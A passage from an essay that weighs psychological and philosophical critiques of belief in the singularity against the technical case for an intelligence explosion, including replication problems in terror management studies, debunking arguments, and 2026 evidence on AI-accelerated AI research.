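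In the experiment with the 34 men, two magazine-style articles appeared to change the number of death-related words by more than one. In the far larger study across 22 laboratories, writing about one's own death changed it by 0.17 on a very similar task. An article, especially one about souls, might conceivably have more effect than the reminder of death itself, but an effect six times as large in groups of eleven looks more like sampling error.

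Hundreds of studies have reported positive results for the theory. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, using several statistical methods that correct for the tendency to publish only successes. The methods gave conflicting results. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the studies reflect real effects, but most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a new experiment to assume a correlation of .18 between the reminder of death and the response.

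Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) draws a much harsher conclusion from the same data. The typical study had about 28 people in each group, and exact repeats of the successful studies with new participants would be expected to succeed only 19% to 25% of the time. By its analysis, chance and selective publication could account for nearly all the positive results. Fifteen results are too strong to be due to chance, but they could reflect mistakes or fraud as well as real effects. The two sides disagree about whether the studies contain any real effect, but agree that readers can't have much confidence in any single study.

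Chen and colleagues suggest about 200 people in each group. Vail and colleagues' second experiment on life extension, which was well above the usual size, had about 90 if the groups were equal. If the effect is as strong as Chen and colleagues recommend assuming, an experiment of that size would have only about a 40% chance of detecting its complete disappearance in one condition. Several of the studies also share authors, including Greenberg and Pyszczynski, who helped to found the theory. This calls for the same caution that critics of the singularity apply to forecasters with a stake in their forecasts. An independent laboratory should repeat the experiments on life extension before anyone uses them to explain Silicon Valley.

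Fear of death may still be important despite the failed experiments, because five minutes of writing in a laboratory is a much weaker reminder of death than a diagnosis, a bereavement or decades of worry. Laakasuo and colleagues also found a link between anxiety about death and approval of uploading that doesn't depend on reminders. But the link is a correlation, and the experiments meant to establish a cause have not done so reliably.

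### Belief in the singularity itself

Nearly all of this research measures people's attitudes to a technology rather than whether they expect it to arrive. Laakasuo's participants judged a fictional scientist, and Lifshin's said how far they supported life extension. Coelho and colleagues, who describe psychological research on the subject as "virtually nonexistent", asked people how they would feel about a singularity and what it would lead to, but not whether there would be one. Expectations matter here because the critics' claim is about belief, and a person can be terrified of superintelligent machines in films, or long to upload their mind, without believing that either will ever be possible.

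These studies also sampled the wrong people for testing the critiques, because the participants were students, online volunteers and visitors to a Finnish library, while the critics mostly write about engineers, investors and futurists. A fear of death that raises a student's ratings on a questionnaire might have no influence on someone who reads test results for a living. The fear might instead influence people in AI more than it influences students, if people who fear death are drawn to work on AI.

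In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and how likely explosive progress would be after that. The combined forecast was 30 years among Asian researchers and 74 among North Americans. If a Christian inheritance led people to expect superhuman machines soon, one would have expected the North Americans to give the shorter forecast. The answers date from 2016, and region is a poor proxy for religion, but the survey is at least evidence of what people who build AI systems believe.

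Grace and colleagues studied forecast dates rather than the motives behind them. The next survey of that kind could include a standard questionnaire on death anxiety and questions about religious upbringing and time spent caring for other people. A link between death anxiety and early dates would still be hard to interpret, because a forecast can cause the fear. Someone who has concluded from the evidence that AI may kill everyone within ten years will probably score high on fear of death.

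## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

Suppose psychologists showed that fear of death leads people to expect the singularity. Critics would count that against the prediction, and believers would answer that why people expect it has no effect on what machines will be able to do. Each side is partly right, and philosophers have worked out fairly precisely where each argument fails.

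### Causes and reasons

The believers' answer relies on the idea of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) credits the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen with coining the term in 1934. Four years later Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist came up with a theory from whether the evidence supports it. He seems to have had a personal reason for making this distinction, though by his own principle that reason has no bearing on whether he was right. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in which he made the distinction in Istanbul, after they had driven him from his post in Berlin.

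Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Someone has suggested that his views on alienation came from it. Even if they did, a reader who wants to reject those views still has to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave for them.

Critics can reply with the example of the Greek poet Xenophanes, who said that if cattle and horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like cattle and horses. As Srinivasan notes, this doesn't prove that the Greeks were wrong, because the gods might really look human. Yet most people feel that it counts somewhat against Greek theology, seemingly because the Greeks would have pictured the gods as human whatever the gods were like, so their picture was no guide to the facts.

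### What a debunking argument can do

Philosophers call an argument like Xenophanes's a debunking argument. In Kahane's version it has two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that the process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth. If both hold, the person isn't justified in holding the belief. Someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin is an obvious case. Another is a doting mother who would have admired her son's actions just as much if he had done the opposite.

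The causal premise is harder to establish than critics often suppose. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. To count against a belief, an off-track cause has to leave no room for good reasons. Marx's illness might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent grounds to believe, or he might have found good reasons later and kept the belief because of them. A critic of Kurzweil therefore has to show not only that he dreads death but that this dread explains how he reads the data, for instance why he chose some historical milestones for his curve and left out others.

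Kahane thinks debunking works best against beliefs that rest on intuition alone. On that view, it threatens some parts of the singularity narrative much more than others. The belief that history must be leading somewhere, or that the universe is meant to wake up, has little support besides intuition. If a critic can explain that intuition by the loss of a religious upbringing, little reason remains to hold the belief. Good's argument about machines that design machines is less vulnerable because it has stated premises, which anyone can examine without knowing anything about Good.

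Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false. Freud made the same point about illusions. Kahane adds that debunking arguments can succeed against both sides of a dispute at once.

Katia Vavova, a philosopher at Mount Holyoke College, thinks debunkers often claim too much. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, she considers the argument that we can't trust our moral beliefs because evolution selected them for helping our ancestors survive. She distinguishes two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that we have no independent proof that our moral beliefs are right. But we have no independent proof that our senses are reliable either, since any test of them would have to use them, so this complaint would undermine everything we believe. The second is that we have good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. Only the second debunks anything, and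 the debunker has to supply the reason because, in Vavova's comparison, beliefs are innocent until proven guilty.

She then argues that the debunker of morality can't supply it, because we can't show that evolution misleads us about right and wrong without knowing something about right and wrong, and the debunker has asked us to set all such knowledge aside.

Critics of the singularity are in a better position because forecasts have dates, so they can check whether hopeful people's past predictions came true later than promised without first deciding whether the singularity will happen. Some of these forecasts were too early and others too late, so the record supports the critics' case, but less than they might expect.

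Wanting intelligent machines leads people to build them, so the wish has some connection with the facts, whereas wanting rain has no effect on the weather. Such a connection is less certain for the wish to live for ever, because effort and money may not be enough to stop ageing. Vavova concludes more generally, in *Irrelevant Influences*, that evidence of an irrelevant influence on a belief undermines the belief in some cases but not in others.

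### A worked example

We can calculate how much a speaker's motive can weaken their testimony. Suppose a listener gives odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that people will be able to upload their minds by 2060. She then hears enthusiasts say that this will happen. To update her odds, she should multiply them by the probability of hearing this if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

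If the enthusiasts are so keen that they would say it with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, she multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1. Her odds stay at 1 to 4, so the enthusiasts' testimony is not evidence for or against uploading.

Now suppose a laboratory with no stake in the matter copies a mouse's brain into a computer, and the copy behaves like the mouse. If this result is six times more likely if uploading will work by 2060 than if it won't, her odds rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. They rise by the same amount whether or not the enthusiasts are afraid of dying.

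Debunking still feels like refutation because it can undo an earlier rise in confidence. The listener might at first have taken the enthusiasts for careful judges, who would make the prediction with probability 0.9 if it were true but only 0.3 if it were false. Hearing them would then have raised her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or from 20% to about 43%. When she learns about their motive, she drops back to 20%. Her confidence has fallen by more than half, although she has learned nothing about brains or computers. Their testimony would push her below 20% only if they were more likely to give it when uploading was impossible than when it was possible. Srinivasan mentions an informant like this, an all-knowing deity who always lies, but enthusiasts are not so consistently wrong.

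A motive can do more harm than this in two ways. First, the listener's starting odds may themselves have come from enthusiasts, and then she should discount those too. Second, motives can affect which results she hears about. Suppose the mouse experiment succeeds with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, which gives the factor of six. Now suppose enthusiasts run ten such experiments independently and announce only that at least one succeeded. At least one success is almost certain if the claim is true, but it also has a 65% chance if the claim is false. The factor falls from six to about one and a half, and her odds reach only 1.5 to 4, or about 28%.

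So a critic who suspects wishful thinking has good reason to ask what the enthusiasts tried and didn't publish.

### What a whole community can miss

Something similar can happen even when nobody hides results, because honest, careful scientists may still measure only what occurred to them to measure. The best argument from feminist philosophers of science rests on this point, and it doesn't depend on diagnosing anyone's private wishes.

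In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino starts from the gap between data and the theories that explain them. Suppose researchers find that people with more of some hormone behave differently. They can conclude that the hormone causes the behaviour only if they assume that hormones control such processes and are not merely by-products of them. Every piece of evidence needs such assumptions, and researchers rarely state them. Social values can get into science through these assumptions without anyone breaking a rule of method.

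Scientists will probably notice an odd assumption held by one colleague, but nobody will notice one they all share. Longino adds that a community which criticises its members rigorously may become more confident in a shared assumption, because it keeps surviving the criticism. Her remedy is criticism from people outside the community. She says this works only if there are places to publish the criticism, the community responds to it and sometimes changes, everyone can appeal to public standards, and participants have roughly equal intellectual authority.

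The usual example comes from the study of human origins. "Man the Hunter" is the story that we became human because men hunted and brought meat home to women. Chae, writing for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, observes that the family in this story resembles the gender norms of sixty years ago more than life thousands of years ago. Pointing that out would not have refuted the story. Longino credits feminist researchers with something better, bringing new phenomena and data into physical anthropology and primate research from the 1970s onwards.

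Forecasts about AI can also reflect the backgrounds of the people who make them. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly not physical. That may be a sensible way to measure software, but it leaves out most nursing, cleaning and childcare, so it is of little use for predicting when machines could manage without people or when people could stop working. A panel with more nurses on it might have noticed this sooner. The AI safety researchers whom Ahmed and colleagues studied recruit, fund and judge one another, so they too may overlook assumptions they all share, even if they argue hard about other things.

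Standpoint theory is the stronger claim that people in a subordinate position can see some things better than the people above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* traces the idea to Marxists, who claimed this advantage for workers. Feminists such as Nancy Hartsock and Hilary Rose claimed it for women, who look after everyone's bodily needs and so are well placed to notice when those needs go unmet. In its modest form the idea is hardly controversial. For example, car mechanics know more than drivers about what is wrong with a car.

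It is hard to decide who has the advantage on a given question. Longino objects that standpoint theorists can't do this without arguing in a circle, and others deny that women share a single standpoint. Most feminist philosophers now hold that a social position sometimes helps people understand particular problems, but that no group is automatically right. A care worker, for example, probably knows more than a roboticist about what it takes to wash a frightened old man, but her job gives her no special insight into how fast chips will improve.

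Longino's remedy has feminist critics too. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement on context-dependent standards. This matters for AI because a diverse group could agree that a machine is safe and be wrong. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, points out that if science needs every perspective, it would seem to need those of racists and sexists as well. Hicks thinks their moral views are reason enough to marginalise them. Anyone who invites outsiders to criticise AI forecasts will also have to decide whose views to marginalise. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, argues that diversity does little good unless institutions also ensure that people get a fair hearing.

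Longino argues that when outside criticism shows researchers that an assumption is shaky, they should become less sure of it, but they don't have to give it up unless it conflicts with the data or with something else they accept. In the mouse example, the listener might learn that everyone who designed the experiment assumed that a mind is nothing but brain activity, and never tested whether the rest of the body matters. She might then treat the result as only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, rather than six times as likely. Her odds would be 2 to 4, or about 33%, which is well below 60% but still higher than where she started.

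Her requirement that a community respond to criticism also applies to the critics, and those who still cite AI's first sixty years of failure don't meet it.

### Reading a prophecy without scoring it

Srinivasan doubts that explaining where a belief came from can show that it isn't knowledge. She imagines a critic telling her that she is a feminist only because of her education, and that she would have different views if she had been educated differently. She answers that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught, because she has thought about women's experiences, including her own. The critic will say that she is already assuming feminism is right. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to settle which of them describes her method correctly. The critic's own standards of knowledge also depend on where he studied, so his argument may undermine itself.

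Kurzweil and his critics are in much the same position. They say his belief comes from wishful thinking, while he says he bases it on price trends. Here, though, there is a neutral test, at least in principle. If prices stopped falling, the trends would no longer support his belief, even if he still wished it were true.

Srinivasan thinks the critic can make believers notice that they are claiming "genealogical luck", meaning that their particular history put them in a position to know what other people don't. This claim is often harmless. The theologian William Paley didn't know that nature only looks designed, and we do, because we were born after Darwin explained it. We can be fairly confident that Darwin's evidence would have persuaded Paley. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model can claim the same kind of luck, provided other people eventually get to see the evidence. Someone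 who just feels that the cosmos has a purpose has no comparable evidence to show them.

Srinivasan also describes critics who examine what a belief does without trying to show that it isn't knowledge. Nietzsche, as she reads him, cared less about whether Christian morality was true than about its effect on people, and the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon asks whose power our ideas about sex sustain. O'Sullivan asks a similar question about superintelligence. The question is worth asking, and the answer may change how we regulate companies, but when the prediction is that a machine may kill us, we still need to ask whether it is true. Tracing an idea to a need also doesn't always discredit it. Queloz argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that an origin in an important practical need can vindicate an idea, and people do have a practical need to notice dangerous machines early.

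*About the "Singularity"* (2013), a post on the blog of the literary magazine Kenyon Review, argues that to ask whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate "is to mistake the nature of prophecy". It points out that nobody in 1914 could have predicted the next hundred years, but that science fiction still shows truthfully what its writers thought about human beings. The post finds the singularity valuable in the same way, as an "unwitting psychological indiscretion". It also likens Kurzweil's promise that the same mind will survive to the promises of Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and contrasts it with Hinduism and Buddhism, in which personality doesn't carry over from one life to the next.

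This is a reasonable way to read a novel, and a historian could learn a lot by reading Kurzweil that way. But Kurzweil meant the dates he published as actual predictions. The post doesn't really set aside the question of truth either, because it ends by calling the idea "religious silliness".

Deuteronomy tells the Israelites to ignore a prophet whose prediction fails. The Book of Jonah presents a harder case for this test. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city. People who warn about AI and ask for a pause also hope their warnings will prevent the disaster they predict. If they succeeded, nobody could tell from the outcome alone whether they had been right.

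### Motives for doubting AI

If wishes can make people believe in the singularity, they can also make people doubt it. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection, which is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He suspected it was common among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. Religious people may have a similar motive if they believe that God made only humans in his image.

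Others want life to go on as it is. A forecast of superhuman AI within a few years is very unwelcome to someone who has just started a medical degree or taken out a thirty-year mortgage. Some people have also built their careers on doubting AI. A scholar who has spent twenty years arguing that intelligent machines are a myth would have to revise much of that work if machines turned out to be intelligent.

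The same reasoning applies to these motives as to the enthusiasts'. If a professor has a 0.9 probability of calling uploading a fantasy whether or not it is one, hearing him say so leaves the listener's odds at 1 to 4. His motives don't refute his arguments, so she should still examine them. Attributing belief in the singularity to fear of death, or criticism of it to vanity, doesn't by itself help settle which side is right.

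In practice, people apply the test mainly to their opponents. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, reviews psychological research on the bias blind spot, our tendency to see bias in others much more readily than in ourselves. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interested bias in the president who ordered it than students who supported it did. We judge other people by what they do but ourselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying so high that lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning. Her calculations will seem fine to her either way, so she needs an instrument that doesn't depend on how she feels.

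He also gives an example of a fair accusation of bias. A man at a school music contest says that Aksel played best, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performance. But if he is also a professional judge, trained to set such loyalties aside, you need to reconsider whether to discount it. In arguments about AI, the nearest equivalent to that training is a good forecasting record, which either an enthusiast or a sceptic can have.

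Testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's wishes. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and he hoped that human creativity would be hard to mechanise. His guess about chess turned out to be wrong in 1997. In 2023 he said that language models had overturned some of his deepest beliefs, and that he found this frightening and depressing. He could be wrong about the models, but wishful thinking cannot explain his change of mind.

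## Which premises of the technical case the critiques reach

Anyone can check the premises of the technical case. Some of the critics' objections concern these premises, but more concern promises that are not part of the case.

### The argument in steps

Good's own version takes up only a few sentences. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in full and looked for its weak points. He argues that, unless something prevents it, machines will match an average human, then surpass the most intelligent human, and eventually be as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Most of the evidence now concerns machines that do AI research, so it is easiest to test the argument in this form:

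1. AI becomes as good as people at AI research.
2. Companies put it to work, and the research speeds up.
3. The returns on research do not shrink fast enough to stop the process.
4. AI ends up far beyond human ability.

Chalmers argues that machines can reach and surpass human intelligence. Evolution produced that intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Surpassing it requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Having children isn't extendible, because if people have better sex "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Machine learning probably qualifies, because someone can improve the learning algorithm or let the machine learn for longer. He judges intelligence purely by behaviour, so a machine that does brilliant research counts as intelligent even if it isn't conscious.

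Chalmers considers the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption. It holds that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

The four steps don't imply uploading, immortality or a purpose in history. Uploading also requires that a person can survive as a copy, and Chalmers discusses it in the same paper as a separate question about consciousness and personal identity. A machine that outdoes every biologist might discover that ageing has hundreds of causes and no cure. A process can also speed itself up without heading for anything, as a forest fire does. A critic who traces the waking universe to Teilhard de Chardin, or uploading to womb envy, may have explained part of the singularity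 narrative, but has not yet given a reason to doubt any of the steps.

### How fast returns shrink

Whether improvement fizzles out, continues steadily or explodes depends on the returns. A simple equation shows how:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here *I* is how good AI is at AI research, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets the initial speed of improvement. The exponent *p* is the strength of the feedback, or how much a better AI speeds up the next improvement. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 per year.

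| *p* | *I* after 3 years | *I* after 4 years | Time for *I* to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 4 | 36 years |
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 | 16 | no finite value | 3.6 years |

When *p* is 0.5, AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. When *p* is 1, as the proportionality thesis implies, it improves exponentially. When *p* is 1.5, *I* reaches 1,600 about five weeks before the end of the fourth year and grows without limit as the year ends. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and exponential growth never produces one.

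No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth that follows a curve like the last one has to slow eventually. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before then. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics set limits, but he sees little reason to think that human beings are anywhere near them. The critique's force therefore depends on how far AI gets before its growth slows.

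Returns can also shrink faster than in any row of the table. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that returns to research will shrink too fast for an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but points out that good ideas usually get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks can also hold up an accelerating process. If engineers can speed up only the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, the whole algorithm can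 run at most ten times faster.

Thorstad also examines the defenders' evidence. For the proportionality thesis, Chalmers mainly cites the difference between Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, who would not have. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Bostrom needs an even stronger assumption for his fastest scenario, that intelligence becomes easier to improve as it rises, which amounts to setting *p* at 2. He supports it with Moore's law, assuming that engineers kept doubling the power of computers with roughly constant effort. But according to the economists Thorstad cites, each doubling took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

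That is a serious objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Chip makers achieved the eighteenfold increase over 43 years, about 7% a year, by hiring people. A company could copy AI researchers far faster than it could hire human ones, if it had the chips to run them. If the supply of researchers grew quickly enough, it could make up for ideas getting harder to find.

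The value of *p* does not depend on anyone's motives. Researchers who long for immortality should find the same value as researchers who dread the machine if both make the same measurements carefully. Their motives might affect which measurements they publish, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Anthropic reports that contributors to its software add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues that on standard economic assumptions this means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But writing code is only part of research, and the figure doesn't show whether AI can decide which experiments are worth running.

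AI can evidently also contribute new ideas. Todd noted that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But those solutions don't show how fast AI research is going or whether its returns are shrinking.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic's own capabilities index put the ratio at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current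 acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress has become twice as fast, AI must have speeded up the researchers by much more than that. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. If that part has not speeded up, the discovery of better methods must be going perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments, and if labour and computing power matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

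Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, finds this alarming. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But her calculation also partly supports Thorstad. If ten times as much research labour only doubles the speed of progress, returns on labour are already shrinking steeply. An explosion would require AI to add labour faster than the value of additional labour declines.

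Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the assessment shows that better AI supplies much more labour than he had expected, and that it counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did, but concludes that "It could still go either way."

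In the equation, progress can double in speed even if *p* is below 1. If *k* rises from 0.5 to 1 while *p* stays at 0.5, *I* reaches 9 after four years instead of 4, but the percentage gain still shrinks every year. One year of faster progress is therefore too short to show that *p* is above 1. Researchers would have to find that the percentage gain keeps growing as AI improves, without help from faster growth in computing power or staff.

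*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. A critic's suspicion about interests is useful here, because Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in a document filed to sell shares to the public, and investors may well have liked hearing it. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that redactions had been made, which makes its conclusion more credible than the company's word alone.

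OpenAI has released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

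*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation for this that fits the dates and doesn't involve an explosion. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it succeeded, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that it had not yet exploited. If this is right, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. A steep fall that continued for another two years would be much harder to explain without a contribution from AI.

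A sevenfold change in this number also does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no such break in their trends. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

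### Intelligence as a single scale

Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) offers a reason to expect these measures to disagree. Adam argued that AI researchers had taken one kind of knower, an educated Western man, as the model for everyone. One of her examples was Soar, a program based on a theory of human problem-solving. The theory drew on experiments in which a few technically educated male students at an American university solved logic and chess puzzles. Adam thought the field valued knowledge that people can write down as rules and neglected physical skills, which women had more often used in caring for others.

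In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that people in power have long used the idea of intelligence to justify ranking men above women and Europeans above the people they colonised. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, ranked races by their supposed ability, and American officials later used intelligence tests to help decide whom to sterilise. Cave thinks this history still encourages people to treat intelligence as a single measure of worth.

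The tests also show how much a single score depends on which questions the designers choose. When the psychologists Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford–Binet test in 1937, they dropped questions on which one sex did much better than the other. That is partly why boys and girls had similar average scores on the revised test, and different questions could have put either sex ahead.

AI companies face the same difficulty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes comparing models from different developers by how well they predict text. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.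 Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated at about the time companies began training models to reason at length. The fourth, which had not, allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Even within programming, a good test score can overstate how often an AI agent writes code that a software team would want to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the people who maintain the software would have turned down about half of the AI-written solutions that had passed a standard programming test.

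Adam and Cave are therefore right to doubt that one scale can rank every mind, and defenders of the technical case have conceded much of this. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers on the quality of the arguments, Eden (2016) admits that the single factor behind IQ scores leaves out creative genius and social competence, and has not helped anyone measure machines. Chalmers first assumes a single measure of intelligence, then rebuilds the argument without one.

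His rebuilt version starts with any ability that, when increased, proportionately increases the ability to build systems that have it. Programming might be one. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, that machine can build a better one, and programming ability explodes. Other abilities rise with it if they are closely enough connected to programming. The argument doesn't depend on a general scale of intelligence, or on any view about whether a brilliant programmer is worth more than a good nurse.

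This repair protects the first three steps better than the fourth. A machine could become a thousand times better at programming and still be clumsy at nursing. Chalmers says that how strongly different abilities correlate is an open question, and he thinks an explosion is more plausible for science than for happiness. If he is right about science, the result could still be enormously powerful and dangerous. But inferring "far better at everything" from "far better at AI research" relies on the single scale that Adam and Cave criticise.

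The choice of scale can also mislead sceptics. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. But on the standard chess scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a program's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers admits that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is another on which it fails. Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by predicting when events will happen, such as when an AI company could replace all its researchers, because the date does not depend on the scale they use.

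Adam's criticism is also more useful for identifying bottlenecks than for diagnosing AI's founders. She was writing about programs whose rules people had entered by hand, while today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which includes nursing manuals and recipes as well as logic. But nobody writes down everything that a skilled technician or a good carer does. If running a data centre or building a chip factory depends on such skills, a shortage of people who have them could slow the whole process, however fast the software improves. That would be a direct objection to the claim about returns, and researchers could test it by measuring how much of the work AI can take over. Unlike the charge that AI expresses a male fantasy, this objection does not depend on the gender of AI researchers.

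### A person as a pattern

Diane Proudfoot's main objection is to uploading. People who expect to live on in a computer usually assume that a person is a pattern and that copying the pattern preserves the person. Hayles objected that a pattern always needs a body, but Proudfoot sees a problem even if the copy has everything it needs.

Suppose a clinic scans Anna's brain and runs two identical copies, one in Oslo and one in Lima. If each copy is Anna, the two copies must be the same person. Yet the one in Oslo may learn Norwegian while the one in Lima is asleep, so they seem to be two people. Choosing one of them as the real Anna would be arbitrary. If the clinic made only one copy, that copy would have no better claim to be Anna, because it would be exactly the same as if the clinic had made another.

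Believers could reply that having a copy is about as good as surviving, even if the copy isn't strictly the same person. They could also propose replacing the brain gradually, as in the story that Laakasuo's participants read, so that there is no obvious moment when the person stops and a copy begins. Whether either reply works is a hard question about personal identity. If both fail, uploading could not make anyone immortal, however good the technology became, and that would damage Kurzweil's case much more than learning that he is afraid to die.

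It would not change the technical case. Chalmers uses brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain, as one reason to think machines can match people. But for that purpose the simulation only has to do what Anna's brain could do, and it doesn't have to be Anna. He also thinks emulation alone would not take AI beyond the human level, because making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

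### Films and hypotheses

Eden complains that critics often attack film plots and think they have refuted a scientific hypothesis. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, although Eden says a body generates no more of it than a potato. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that plot. Most of the essayists he had studied explicitly rejected the robot uprising of *The Terminator*, and he says some journalists attributed film plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from such stories.

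Eden's complaint is fair about much of the press, and about anyone who treats a joke about Skynet, the villain of *The Terminator*, as a rebuttal of Good's argument. But he also notes that scientists and philosophers have used films to explain the singularity, so the critics didn't create the confusion alone. His complaint also doesn't apply to Geraci, Adam or Proudfoot, who work from serious books and research programmes. Where Geraci's comparison doesn't address the technical case, that is because he is writing about promises that Moravec and Kurzweil did make.

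Eden also distinguishes forecasts in which machines become superintelligent from those in which people do, by merging with technology, and this distinction explains more of the disagreement. Writers usually present the machines as a danger and the improved people as a triumph over disease and ageing. Critics who write about salvation and escape from the body mostly have the improved people in mind, so their criticism mostly doesn't answer warnings about machines.

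### Whether people let it happen

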